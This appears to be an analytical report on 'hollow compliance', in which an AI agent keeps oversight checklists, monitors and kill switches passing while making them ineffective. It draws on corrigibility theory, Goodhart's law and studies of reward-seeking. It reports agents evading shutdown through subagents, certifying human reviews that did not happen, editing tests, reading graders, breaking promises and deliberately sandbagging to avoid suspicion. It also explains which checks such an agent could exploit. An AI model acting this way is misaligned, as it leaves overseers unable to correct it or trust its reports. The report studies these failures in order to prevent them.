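# Hollow compliance: oversight that keeps running but no longer constrains an AI agent

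## How oversight can stay in place and stop constraining

Oversight of an AI agent means that people observe it, judge its conduct, and correct or stop it. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps by acting on other software or on the world. An agent that runs an organisation's computer systems can end up running the ones people use to monitor it, so its developers may give it a duty to preserve oversight, which is an instruction or objective to maintain and repair oversight as well as not attack it. In hollow compliance, the agent meets the requirements of this duty that are checked, while oversight loses its power to change what the agent does.

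A hypothetical wholesale firm has an agent that orders stock, books lorries and pays suppliers. The agent also maintains the monitor that logs its actions and the switch that halts it, because it already manages the servers both run on. Every quarter an auditor works through a checklist, and every item passes. The monitor ran 99.9% of the time, alerts reached the duty manager's inbox, and the switch responded to its test signal. The duty manager decided on every request for approval, and the records are complete.

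Yet nobody at the firm could stop the agent from doing something ruinous. After two years of repairs and upgrades, the monitor now reports how many orders the agent placed and how quickly, and those figures look the same whether or not the orders make sense. The switch halts the main program, but the agent has since handed much of its work to smaller programs that keep running. Halting those too would strand the lorries and leave wages unpaid, because the firm no longer employs anyone who can do the work by hand. The duty manager gets about two hundred routine requests a day and approves each one in seconds.

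Every line of the checklist is true. Each one is an indicator, a measurable stand-in for working oversight, and still measures what it always did. The definition of hollow compliance leaves open whether the agent intended any of this.

Sociologists have described a similar problem in human organisations. They use "decoupling" to mean a gap between what an organisation says and what it does. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, drew attention to a different gap, in which an organisation can follow its own policy faithfully and still not achieve the policy's purpose.

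### Why an agent would look after its own safeguards

The idea that an AI agent should help people to correct it has a standard source. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the incentives that a goal-directed agent has by default to resist. Their informal definition has four conditions:

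1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers of the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

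An agent can tolerate shutdown and refrain from deceit by doing nothing, but it has to act to repair safety measures and preserve its overseers' ability to correct it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, contains a short list of "hard constraints". These restrict what Claude itself does and set no goals for it to promote. This means, for example, that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent somebody else's bioweapons attack. Anthropic accepts that drawback for the sake of predictability, and points out that refusing or staying passive always satisfies every hard constraint. An auditor can check such a rule by looking for a forbidden act. By contrast, an agent breaches a duty to preserve oversight if it does nothing while a monitor fails. Somebody therefore has to decide how much maintenance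 is enough and how to tell, which leads to the use of checklists.

Even if an agent never resists its overseers, shutting it down can stop less and less of what it has set in motion. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose designers have made it indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. The agent is about to automate the heavy machinery on a building site and will write the control software itself. They prove that such an agent would not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machinery halts when someone presses the button.

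They also saw a danger that an agent trying without limit to stay stoppable might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. They left open how much the agent should sacrifice for this duty.

Later writers have extended the active part further. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word in the broadest possible sense, for AI systems that help people find out whether they built the right system, stay informed about its behaviour, and remain in effective control of their resources. In an example from *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), an agent learns English so that the English speaker it answers to can correct it in words. These versions are much closer to what people want from oversight than a working off switch is, but they are much harder to audit because effective control, unlike a working switch, can't be checked with a yes-or-no question.

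Any version of the active duty requires the agent to know its safeguards in detail. To repair a monitor, it needs to know what the monitor records, where the records go, who reads them and what a healthy reading looks like. To keep an off-switch working through a rebuild of the servers, it needs a list of everything the switch has to reach, including programs the agent started itself. An agent that knows all this also knows which properties of the safeguards people check and which they don't.

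Soares and colleagues had a related worry about penalties. If an agent has reasons to mislead its programmers, a penalty for "deception" gives it a reason to search for ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the definition. The researchers thought it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is sure to fail. An agent whose duty is written as a list of requirements has reason to run the same kind of search if it would gain from weak oversight. The list can also fail without any such motive, through proxy failure, in which a measure stops tracking what it was meant to track. The wholesale firm's agent could have reached its present state by choosing, at each repair, the easiest fix that still passed the checklist.

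### The chain from conduct to effect

Oversight constrains an agent through a chain of steps. Harmful conduct has to produce a signal that harmless conduct does not. The overseer, the person or body that receives the signals and may intervene, has to judge the signal correctly and act on that judgement. The intervention then has to change what the agent does.

Other papers give similar lists. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only if they have sufficient causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. They exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system, such as a malfunctioning stop button. For agents, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) requires a boundary on the agent's authority, a checkpoint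 that depends on the risk, an independent basis for judgement, and a stopping effect.

Oversight can lose one necessary part and still look intact. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received grades below their teachers' predictions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, so its members could not correct any problems they noticed. Reviewers can also approve outputs without exercising judgement. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases of AI-assisted military targeting in which officers approved the system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system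 had classified the target.

The last link must come before the agent does anything irreversible. If the agent asks for approval only afterwards, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that rolling a system back requires a well-defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken consequential steps in the world.

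A constructed example with invented figures makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that a stop happens only after the monitor raises a flag. The monitor flags 90% of harmful acts and 5% of harmless ones. Overseers act on 80% of flags. The switch works 95% of the time. Oversight then stops

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 68.4% of harmful acts, and

0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 3.8% of harmless ones.

The gap between those two numbers, 64.6 percentage points, is a fair measure of how far oversight constrains the agent. It tells how much likelier the agent is to meet a stop when it does harm than when it doesn't. In general the gap equals

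(flag rate for harmful acts − flag rate for harmless acts) × (share of flags acted on) × (reliability of the switch).

The first factor is the monitor's informativeness, meaning how much its signals differ between harmful and harmless conduct. Because the three factors multiply, the gap disappears if any one of them falls to zero.

| Arrangement | Harmful / harmless acts flagged | Flags acted on | Switch works | Harmful acts stopped | Harmless acts stopped | Gap (points) |
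|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working oversight | 90% / 5% | 80% | 95% | 68.4% | 3.8% | 64.6 |
| Random flags | 5.85% / 5.85% | 80% | 95% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0 |
| Overseers rarely act | 90% / 5% | 2% | 95% | 1.71% | 0.095% | 1.6 |
| Switch rarely works | 90% / 5% | 80% | 3% | 2.16% | 0.12% | 2.0 |

A checklist of components gives the same result for all four arrangements, because each has a running monitor, overseers with the authority to act, and a switch. It therefore can't distinguish the top row from the others. For that reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes that evaluators measure detection, the quality of interventions, the time and mental load they take, and how well things recover afterwards, instead of the presence of an approval widget.

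The row with random flags deserves a second look. Its flag rate of 5.85% is not arbitrary. If one act in a hundred is harmful, the working monitor flags 0.9% of all acts correctly and 4.95% of them falsely, which adds up to 5.85%. A monitor that flags the same share at random therefore produces just as many alerts per week as before, and overseers who treat the alerts as before make just as many stops. Every activity total matches. Meanwhile the share of harmful acts that oversight stops has fallen from 68.4% to 4.4%. When overseers stop responding, or the switch fails, at least the number of stops collapses and somebody might wonder why. (They might also take it as a sign that the agent has been behaving well.)

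The gap can shrink sharply without any single factor collapsing. If each of the three factors halves, the gap shrinks to an eighth of its former size, about 8 points, but a manager who looked at only one factor would see a moderate decline.

The example assumes that overseers act on true and false flags alike, but better overseers would investigate. If they acted on 95% of flags on harmful acts and 20% of flags on harmless ones, even the random monitor would leave a gap of about 4 points, because investigation recovers some of the information the monitor lost. This works only for acts that happen to be flagged, and only if the overseers have another source to consult. They would learn nothing new by going back to the same monitor, which is why *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls for an independent basis for judgement.

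Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the ability to detect failures the essential condition for all oversight. In the formula, detection is also necessary but has no special rank, because an overseer who detects every failure but can't stop any of them doesn't constrain the agent. Part of the difference is terminology. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures before or during a system's operation, and use "oversight" for governance and review after the fact, where detection naturally comes first. In this report, "oversight" covers the whole chain.

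### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The chain describes whether oversight changes what an agent does, but not when oversight leaves people better off. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a set of conditions under which people are better off with oversight, for the simplest possible intervention, a single request to shut down.

Their shutdown problem is a causal model that contains the path

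D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

D₁ is whatever the agent does before anyone decides about shutdown. H is the human's request, and H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is the agent's response. S records whether the agent and any subagents (programs it created to do part of its work) have shut down, and S = 0 means they have. U is how good the outcome is for the human, with 0 as a neutral baseline.

Carey and Everitt illustrate the model with a future chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, which is an influence of D₁ on H. Or it could receive the request and open a new chat window, which is a bad choice at D₂. The model separates the agent's response from the shutdown itself because an agent may respond correctly and still not shut down, if it earlier launched subagents that ignore the request. A person can also pull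 the plug, which shuts the agent down regardless of its response.

They then define three conditions. Obedience is the property that the agent shuts down whenever anyone requests it:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The notation do(H = 0), from the theory of causal inference, means setting the request to "shut down" in the model, whether or not the human would ever have made it. Obedience is therefore a claim about what would happen if the request were made. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, which excludes only shutdown requests that the human makes and the agent does not carry out. If overseers never ask, any switch satisfies the weaker version, even a disconnected one. A log in which the agent never refused a shutdown request is evidence only for this weaker version.

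Vigilance concerns the human. Write I for everything the human can observe when deciding, and U₀ for the value the human would get if the agent shut down. The human is vigilant if

E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I] implies H = 0.

A human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given the available information, letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than stopping it. They may also request shutdown when it isn't necessary, so someone who always requests it is trivially vigilant.

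Caution requires that shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off than the neutral baseline:

E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that stopping it would be a disaster. Even a perfectly vigilant human would then have no reason to ask it to stop.

Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6 states that the three conditions together guarantee E[U] ≥ 0: on average the human does at least as well as the baseline. The proof is short enough to sketch. Divide everything the human might observe into two groups. In the first, continuing looks worse than stopping. There a vigilant human requests shutdown, an obedient agent shuts down, and so the outcome is U₀. In the second group continuing looks at least as good as stopping, so whatever happens, the human expects no less than U₀. Averaging over both groups gives

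E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution.

Much of this must come from outside the agent. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) restates the three conditions for a setting in which neither party sees everything, and proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent can respond properly to shutdown and still leave people worse off in expectation, or it can be beneficial and resist shutdown. Nayebi proves that a particular agent design is beneficial by assuming a vigilant overseer and a safe shutdown, then applying Proposition 6. Even a perfect record of deference therefore gives no assurance of benefit by itself. Carey and Everitt state that their combined property belongs jointly to an agent and a particular human.

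Obedience and vigilance must also hold with probability one, so the theorem doesn't cover even the healthy arrangement in the worked example, with its 95% switch and overseers who act on 80% of flags. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short of this standard in some cases, and they leave it to later work to determine how nearly the conditions must hold. Proposition 6 is more useful as a list of what can go missing than as a test that a real firm might pass.

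### Which condition each failure breaks

At the wholesale firm, the switch halts the main program but leaves the smaller ones running. This breaks obedience, because the definition of S counts the agent as shut down only when its subagents are too. The auditor's indicator checked only whether the switch answered a test signal, so it did not test for this. Nayebi's formal measure is better. It equals 1 exactly when waiting for the human and receiving the reply "off" leads to a state in which the agent is off, and 0 otherwise. A firm that could compute it would know whether that reply shuts the agent down, but not whether anyone would ever send it.

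Caution fails when the switch works but the firm cannot afford to use it. Suppose that letting the agent carry on costs the firm 50, while stopping it costs 80 in stranded lorries and unpaid wages. A vigilant overseer compares the two and leaves the agent running. The firm loses 50 even though the agent would obey any request and the overseer made the right choice.

Vigilance fails when an overseer has access to information that favours stopping the agent but is unwilling to ask it to stop. The duty manager who approves two hundred requests a day may be in this position, if the requests contain the warning signs and the manager no longer reads them.

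With an uninformative monitor, a vigilant overseer may stop nothing, because vigilance is relative to what the human can see. Suppose nine in ten of the agent's tasks are harmless and worth 10 each to the firm, the tenth is harmful and costs it 50, and a stopped task is worth 0. If the monitor tells the two kinds apart, a vigilant overseer stops every harmful task, and the firm gains 9 per task on average. If it shows the same green light for both, letting a task continue is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so a vigilant overseer stops nothing and every harmful task goes through. This happens even though the agent is obedient and cautious and the expected benefit is above zero, as Proposition 6 guarantees.

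So a blinded overseer can still count as vigilant, and hollow compliance can satisfy all three conditions. The theorem sets a lower bound on the average outcome without requiring that oversight catch anything.

The outcome changes if the harmful task is worth −200 instead of −50. Continuing is then worth −11 on average, so vigilance requires the overseer to stop every task, whether or not the light is green. Carey and Everitt calculate these expectations from the agent's actual policy, not from the overseer's beliefs about it. An overseer who trusts the light and lets the agent run would therefore fail the condition and have no way to find out. They note that more information about what the agent is going to do helps a human to be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests. Under a duty to preserve oversight that aimed only at the three conditions, that help would count as a convenience, even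 though it raises the firm's average result from 4 to 9 in the original case.

Carey and Everitt concede that an agent could meet their conditions and still influence its overseer's moods or preferences, provided that it did enough good to make up for it. Their example is an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A related property, non-obstruction, partly addresses this gap because it depends on whether the agent would still obey if the human's wishes changed.

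### Sabotage and decay

Hollow compliance resembles two other problems that need different remedies. One is open sabotage. Soares and colleagues list ways a capable agent might resist a shutdown button: disabling the shutdown code, physically preventing anyone from pressing the button, psychologically manipulating the programmers, or constructing new agents without buttons. The first two leave a component missing or broken, and an ordinary inspection has a fair chance of finding the fault, whereas the wholesale firm's agent would pass that inspection. Manipulating the programmers and constructing new agents are closer to hollow compliance, because the original button stays in place and works when tested.

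Hollow compliance differs from sabotage in that the checked requirements are still met. Intent doesn't distinguish the two. An agent could weaken its overseers' power on purpose, choosing this method because the checks would still pass, and another agent could break a monitor by accident during an upgrade.

Oversight can also decay without any agent causing it. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose oversight assumes that somebody on board can take the wheel when rain blinds the sensors. If the operator starts using it to transport children, who can't take the wheel, that oversight is lost even though the car and the written procedure haven't changed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on decades of automation research to trace how overseeing agents wears down the people who do it, and warns of a possible feedback loop in which training reinforces the degraded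 oversight. Both kinds of decay can happen even if the agent has no duty towards its monitors. Other oversight, such as Ofqual's advisory group, never worked in the first place.

From outside, decay and hollow compliance can look identical, with full checklists and nobody able to stop anything. The difference is that in hollow compliance, the way the agent carries out its duty removes the overseers' power or hides the loss. Decay can therefore turn into hollow compliance. If the duty manager at the wholesale firm is worn out from overwork alone, that is decay. It becomes hollow compliance if the agent's records show that approvals now take two seconds each and the agent still certifies that a person reviewed every request. The agent has then met the requirement that is checked but failed Soares and colleagues' third condition, under which it should at least have told someone that a safety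 measure had broken. A firm that mistook this for ordinary fatigue would hire a second duty manager and leave the agent's instructions unchanged.

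## Why a duty checked by indicators can be met without its purpose

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become worse evidence once people use it as a target. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart noted that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording in an essay on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

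At the wholesale firm, high monitor uptime was probably good evidence of useful alerts while people still ran the servers. A monitor that stayed up 99.9% of the time usually had an engineer who looked after it and would also have kept its alerts useful. Then the firm made uptime a requirement and gave an agent the job of meeting it. The agent can raise uptime without doing any of the engineer's other work, so the auditor can no longer infer much about the alerts from high uptime.

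Manheim and Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four mechanisms, and each has a counterpart in oversight:

- A firm that picks the monitor with the highest score partly picks the one with the luckiest score.
- A relationship that holds over the usual range can fail at the extremes. Raising uptime from 90% to 99% may make a monitor more useful, while the last hundredth of a percent may require stripping out the features that make it slow.
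- Raising the measure may have no effect on what people wanted it to indicate, as when an agent keeps restarting a monitor whose alert rules are years out of date.
- Somebody with other aims may exploit the measure, knowing that people rely on it.

Only exploitation requires an agent that stands to gain from weak oversight.

### What happens to attributes missing from the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete list of goals is harmful. In their model, a state of the world consists of L attributes, and a human's utility U rises whenever any of them rises. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Past some point, one attribute can therefore grow only if another shrinks. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

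The human can't write down everything that matters, so gives the robot (meaning any AI agent) a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes that matter, where J < L. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a listed attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled yet. The proof holds even if the robot has no preference about the omitted attribute.

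In a constructed example, an agent has 12 units of effort to divide between a monitor's uptime, u, and the quality of its signals, q. The monitor's value to the overseer is √(u × q), but the firm rewards only uptime.

| Effort on uptime (rewarded) | Effort on signal quality | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 11 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that starts in the top row improves the monitor at first. Anyone who tested the indicator then would see uptime and true value rise together, and might reasonably conclude that uptime was worth rewarding. After the even split, each further unit of uptime reduces true value by more than the one before, and the last unit removes all that was left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in an example about recommending online content, where designers can easily measure advertising revenue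 but can hardly measure community well-being. Whichever two of the example's four attributes the proxy included, overall utility eventually fell below its starting level.

An omitted attribute can also fall to its floor without doing any harm. If the monitor's true value were u + q, every row of the table would give 12, and the agent could abandon signal quality without reducing that value. The second theorem gives the condition that makes the loss unavoidable. For every level v, the feasible states with utility of at least v must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising any increasing proxy eventually brings utility down to any chosen level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without it, the guarantee fails for some proxy. Given some technical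 assumptions, diminishing returns to every attribute are enough to satisfy the condition.

In the monitor example, the worst outcome is a useless monitor, which has a value of zero. Its value would be negative if overseers trusted it and stopped looking elsewhere.

Oversight resembles the square-root case much more than the sum, because detection, response and a working switch multiply.

The theorems assume that the proxy keeps rising with the listed attributes, whereas a checklist has pass marks. Suppose 6 units of effort are enough for 99.9% uptime. An agent with no other work would have 6 units left and no reason not to spend them on signal quality. But the wholesale firm's agent also has orders to place, and the firm measures those too. If all the spare effort goes to orders, signal quality gets nothing and the monitor's value is √(6 × 0) = 0. A pass mark therefore protects the unlisted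 attribute only while no other rewarded work competes for the same effort.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a human can avoid the loss by revising the proxy often enough. Their result assumes that the human sees the state of the world before each revision, and they stress that the robot must not hinder the revisions. Both assumptions are hard to meet when the neglected attribute is oversight itself. A firm that left delivery times out of the proxy would soon hear from its customers, but leaving out signal quality would be harder to notice because the people who might notice it depend on those signals.

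### Proxies for control in society and in organisations

Paul Christiano described this happening to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, and that measurable stand-ins would stop matching what people want. Several of his examples involve stand-ins for control. One contrasts increasing somebody's wealth on paper with increasing their effective control over resources. In another, law enforcement reduces complaints and makes people report that they feel safer, eventually by hiding its own failures and suppressing complaints.

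Christiano expected people to notice such problems for a while and respond with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions. As the systems grew more complex, people would no longer be able to work out these fixes unaided. They would have to automate that work and also judge its results by some measurable standard. Christiano argued for this forecast but offered no experiment. A firm that asks an agent to maintain the agent's own monitors is in a similar position to the one he predicted.

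Human organisations have long kept up formal arrangements that do little. Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the original account of decoupling, argued that schools, hospitals and other bodies adopt formal rules largely because the outside world expects them to, then keep those rules separate from daily work, avoid close inspection and rely on everyone's good faith.

The comparison with an AI agent fails in two ways. First, decoupling often protects the real work, because teachers know what teaching is for and carry on with it whatever the forms require. An agent that repairs a monitor to satisfy a checklist may have no such informal practice. Second, a decoupled school avoids inspectors because closer inspection would expose it. The wholesale firm's agent could welcome an auditor every day and pass, as long as the auditor checked only the items on the list.

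### Neglect, training and deliberate choice

An agent can arrive at hollow compliance through neglect, through its training, or by choice. Neglect requires the least of the agent, which doesn't need to know what an overseer is. It only needs a list of checks to satisfy and something else to spend its effort on, or an easy repair that passes the checks and a harder one that works.

Training can also produce hollow compliance before anybody gives the agent a monitor to look after. In reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program or a person, scores the model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For training to favour hollow compliance, the model must sometimes try a repair that only looks adequate, and the grader must sometimes score it above one that is adequate.

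Suppose that half of a model's repairs in training are thorough and half are cosmetic, and that the grader checks only whether a status light is green by the deadline. Cosmetic repairs pass 90% of the time. Thorough ones take longer and pass 60% of the time. If each kind becomes more common in proportion to how often it passes, the cosmetic share after one round is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%,

and after five rounds it is 88%. The Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection, gives the same first step. The covariance between being cosmetic and passing is 0.075. Dividing this by the average pass rate of 0.75 gives a rise of 10 percentage points.

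Real training is messier than this, but *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to it. Its experiment used a very simple model, a table of action probabilities. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the actions also had a trait that the reward ignored. This trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and rarer when it correlated negatively. If no action had the trait at the start, it couldn't spread. By the same logic, a model whose repairs were all thorough at the start would stay thorough, even under the careless grader in the example.

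A model can learn cosmetic repairs in this way without any concept of a grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking. Reward-hacking means taking actions that the designers didn't intend but that earn a high reward. A well-known game-playing program did this by steering its boat in circles, without any representation of reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the answer. A reward-seeker may still behave well. In one of Meinke's cases, a model sees that it could cheat on a programming test, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly. Such an agent would repair a monitor thoroughly as long as it expected someone to check.

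Deliberate choice requires the most from the agent, which needs an aim that weak oversight would serve, knowledge of what people check, and some freedom over how it carries out repairs. The aim doesn't have to be hostile. For example, an agent that wants to get its orders out on time has a reason to prefer overseers who rarely interrupt it.

If the firm added signal quality to its checklist, an agent that had merely neglected it would start working on it. A reward-seeking agent would work on whatever the new test could measure. An agent that wanted weak oversight would look for something else the checklist left out.

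### What the agent learns from repairing safeguards

To repair a monitor, an agent has to predict what each repair would do. Suppose the wholesale firm's monitor fails as the volume of records grows. One repair would restore the full description of every order, and another only the number of orders. The agent has to predict whether the alerts will resume, or it can't tell whether it has fixed anything. To judge whether the repair is any good, it also has to predict whether someone reading the alerts could tell a sensible order from a ruinous one.

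An agent that understands how the safeguard works and how people check it can sort the possible repairs into those that would work, those that would visibly fail, and those that would pass inspection without working. Nobody has to teach it to recognize the last category.

An agent that doesn't know what a monitor is for can't deliberately make a deceptive repair, but it also can't notice when a repair that restores the green light has ruined the monitor. Hiding the monitor's purpose would therefore make hollow compliance by neglect more likely. A firm can still withhold the details of some of its checks without hiding that purpose.

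An agent with this kind of knowledge won't necessarily misuse it. A competent human engineer also knows which repairs would fool the boss. The firm relies on the engineer's motives and on colleagues who might notice. It has weaker grounds for relying on either when an AI agent does all the maintenance.

### Penalties and the search for loopholes

One response is to penalise deceptive repairs and every other known way of weakening oversight. Soares and colleagues object that an agent with reasons to mislead people would then search for methods that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. The penalty discourages some methods, but the agent would still benefit just as much from people's false beliefs. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

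Some invented numbers help to test the argument. Suppose that misleading the overseers by a listed method is worth 10 to the agent and carries a penalty of 100, so the agent doesn't do it. An unlisted method would be worth 6. The agent would find one with probability p, at a search cost of c. Searching then pays whenever

6p > c.

The penalty doesn't appear in this inequality, so raising it from 100 to 1,000 would do nothing to discourage the search.

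A broad ban can deter more than a precise list if the agent is unsure how people will apply the ban. If there is a probability r that they would count the new method as deception, the method is worth 6 − 100r, which is negative once r exceeds 6%. The ban's advantage shrinks if the agent can learn how people apply it and look for methods with a low r.

Penalties also do some good even when the agent goes ahead with the search. Misleading its overseers gains the agent 10 without the penalty, but at most 6 with it, minus c, the effort of searching. For a weak agent, p may be so small that it never searches. Laws against fraud work on people in roughly this way. Soares and colleagues are concerned with more capable agents, for which p is high and c is low, and they object to building a system that runs the search at all.

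An agent will search for ways to mislead people only if it gains from misleading them and is able to consider doing so. Soares and colleagues accept the second condition. They write that simple, less powerful agents are straightforward to shut down, and that the problem begins when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to think of ways round the shutdown button. An agent too limited to represent its overseers' beliefs would not search for ways to influence them.

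Training might still lead an agent to exploit a loophole that the agent never looked for. Soares and colleagues mention an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to evolve an electronic oscillator. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The circuit had no aims and considered no options. It exploited the loophole because the algorithm tried many designs and kept the ones that scored well. A training process that penalises listed forms of deception could produce unlisted ones in the same way.

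An agent that gains nothing from misleading its overseers would have no reason to search, because the gain of 6 becomes 0 and no value of p makes searching worthwhile. Soares and colleagues wanted this kind of agent, one that never has the incentive. It could still neglect its monitors, because an honest agent with too much work and a checklist to satisfy will also look for easy repairs that pass.

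### Evidence that training teaches models to please graders

A model that does what its grader rewards is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intended, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and some other authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

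The researchers first tried describing one authority at a time. This failed because the models treated one authority's liking something as evidence that the others liked it too. Describing two authorities with opposing preferences removed that ambiguity.

For a habit f, such as using double quotation marks in code, they calculated

gap = logit R(grader prefers f, other prefers the opposite) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite, other prefers f),

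where R is how often the model shows the habit and logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known authority, and it mostly identified the right one. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

They then applied it at four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew over the run, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which is some evidence that the later models weren't simply easier to influence in general. The increase in the grader's influence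 was clear in short programming tasks and weaker or uncertain in some others.

In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The percentages are how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
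|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The model from late in training already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded task completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise nine times out of ten, even though those documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task completed. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, the difference was also small early in training and large later.

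Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the one based on Kimi K2.5, up from 2. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so the researchers concluded that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders.

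Models also appear to find out about their graders unprompted. In some evaluations, the o3 models looked for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case Anthropic reported, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

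These findings are relevant to a duty to preserve oversight because the study's definition of a grader includes a monitor in deployment, and would plausibly include a quarterly auditor too. A model whose honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards could maintain the audited features of a monitor and neglect the rest, but the study didn't measure this. Ten of the 14 coding evaluations involved dilemmas such as whether to disable an oversight monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code in those ten. The tasks were mostly short, the increase during training comes from one run, and the results are for intermediate versions of o3 without safety training.

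*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a failure to find the effect is hard to interpret, because their own measurements became reliable only after many revisions of the documents and the training recipe. Olmo may have no such tendency, or the documents may not have changed what it had learned about its grader. Either way, the o3 result doesn't show that reinforcement learning always teaches models to please their graders.

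In theory, training runs might differ partly because some are more diverse than others. A mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking could be very rare at the start and still dominate after training if the training was diverse enough. Writing tidy code helps only on coding tasks, whereas working out what the grader wants helps on almost every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which would let researchers test such arguments quantitatively.

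If diverse training does have this effect, the agents that firms would most like to put in charge of their systems are also the most likely to have learned to please graders, because such work requires training on many kinds of task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says the main near-term danger from such systems is that they try to perform well only in ways that people can check. It also warns that their motivations may change during deployment, for instance through context shared between copies of the model. An agent that maintained its monitors properly in its first month might therefore treat them differently after two years of repairs.

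## Monitors that run but tell the overseer little

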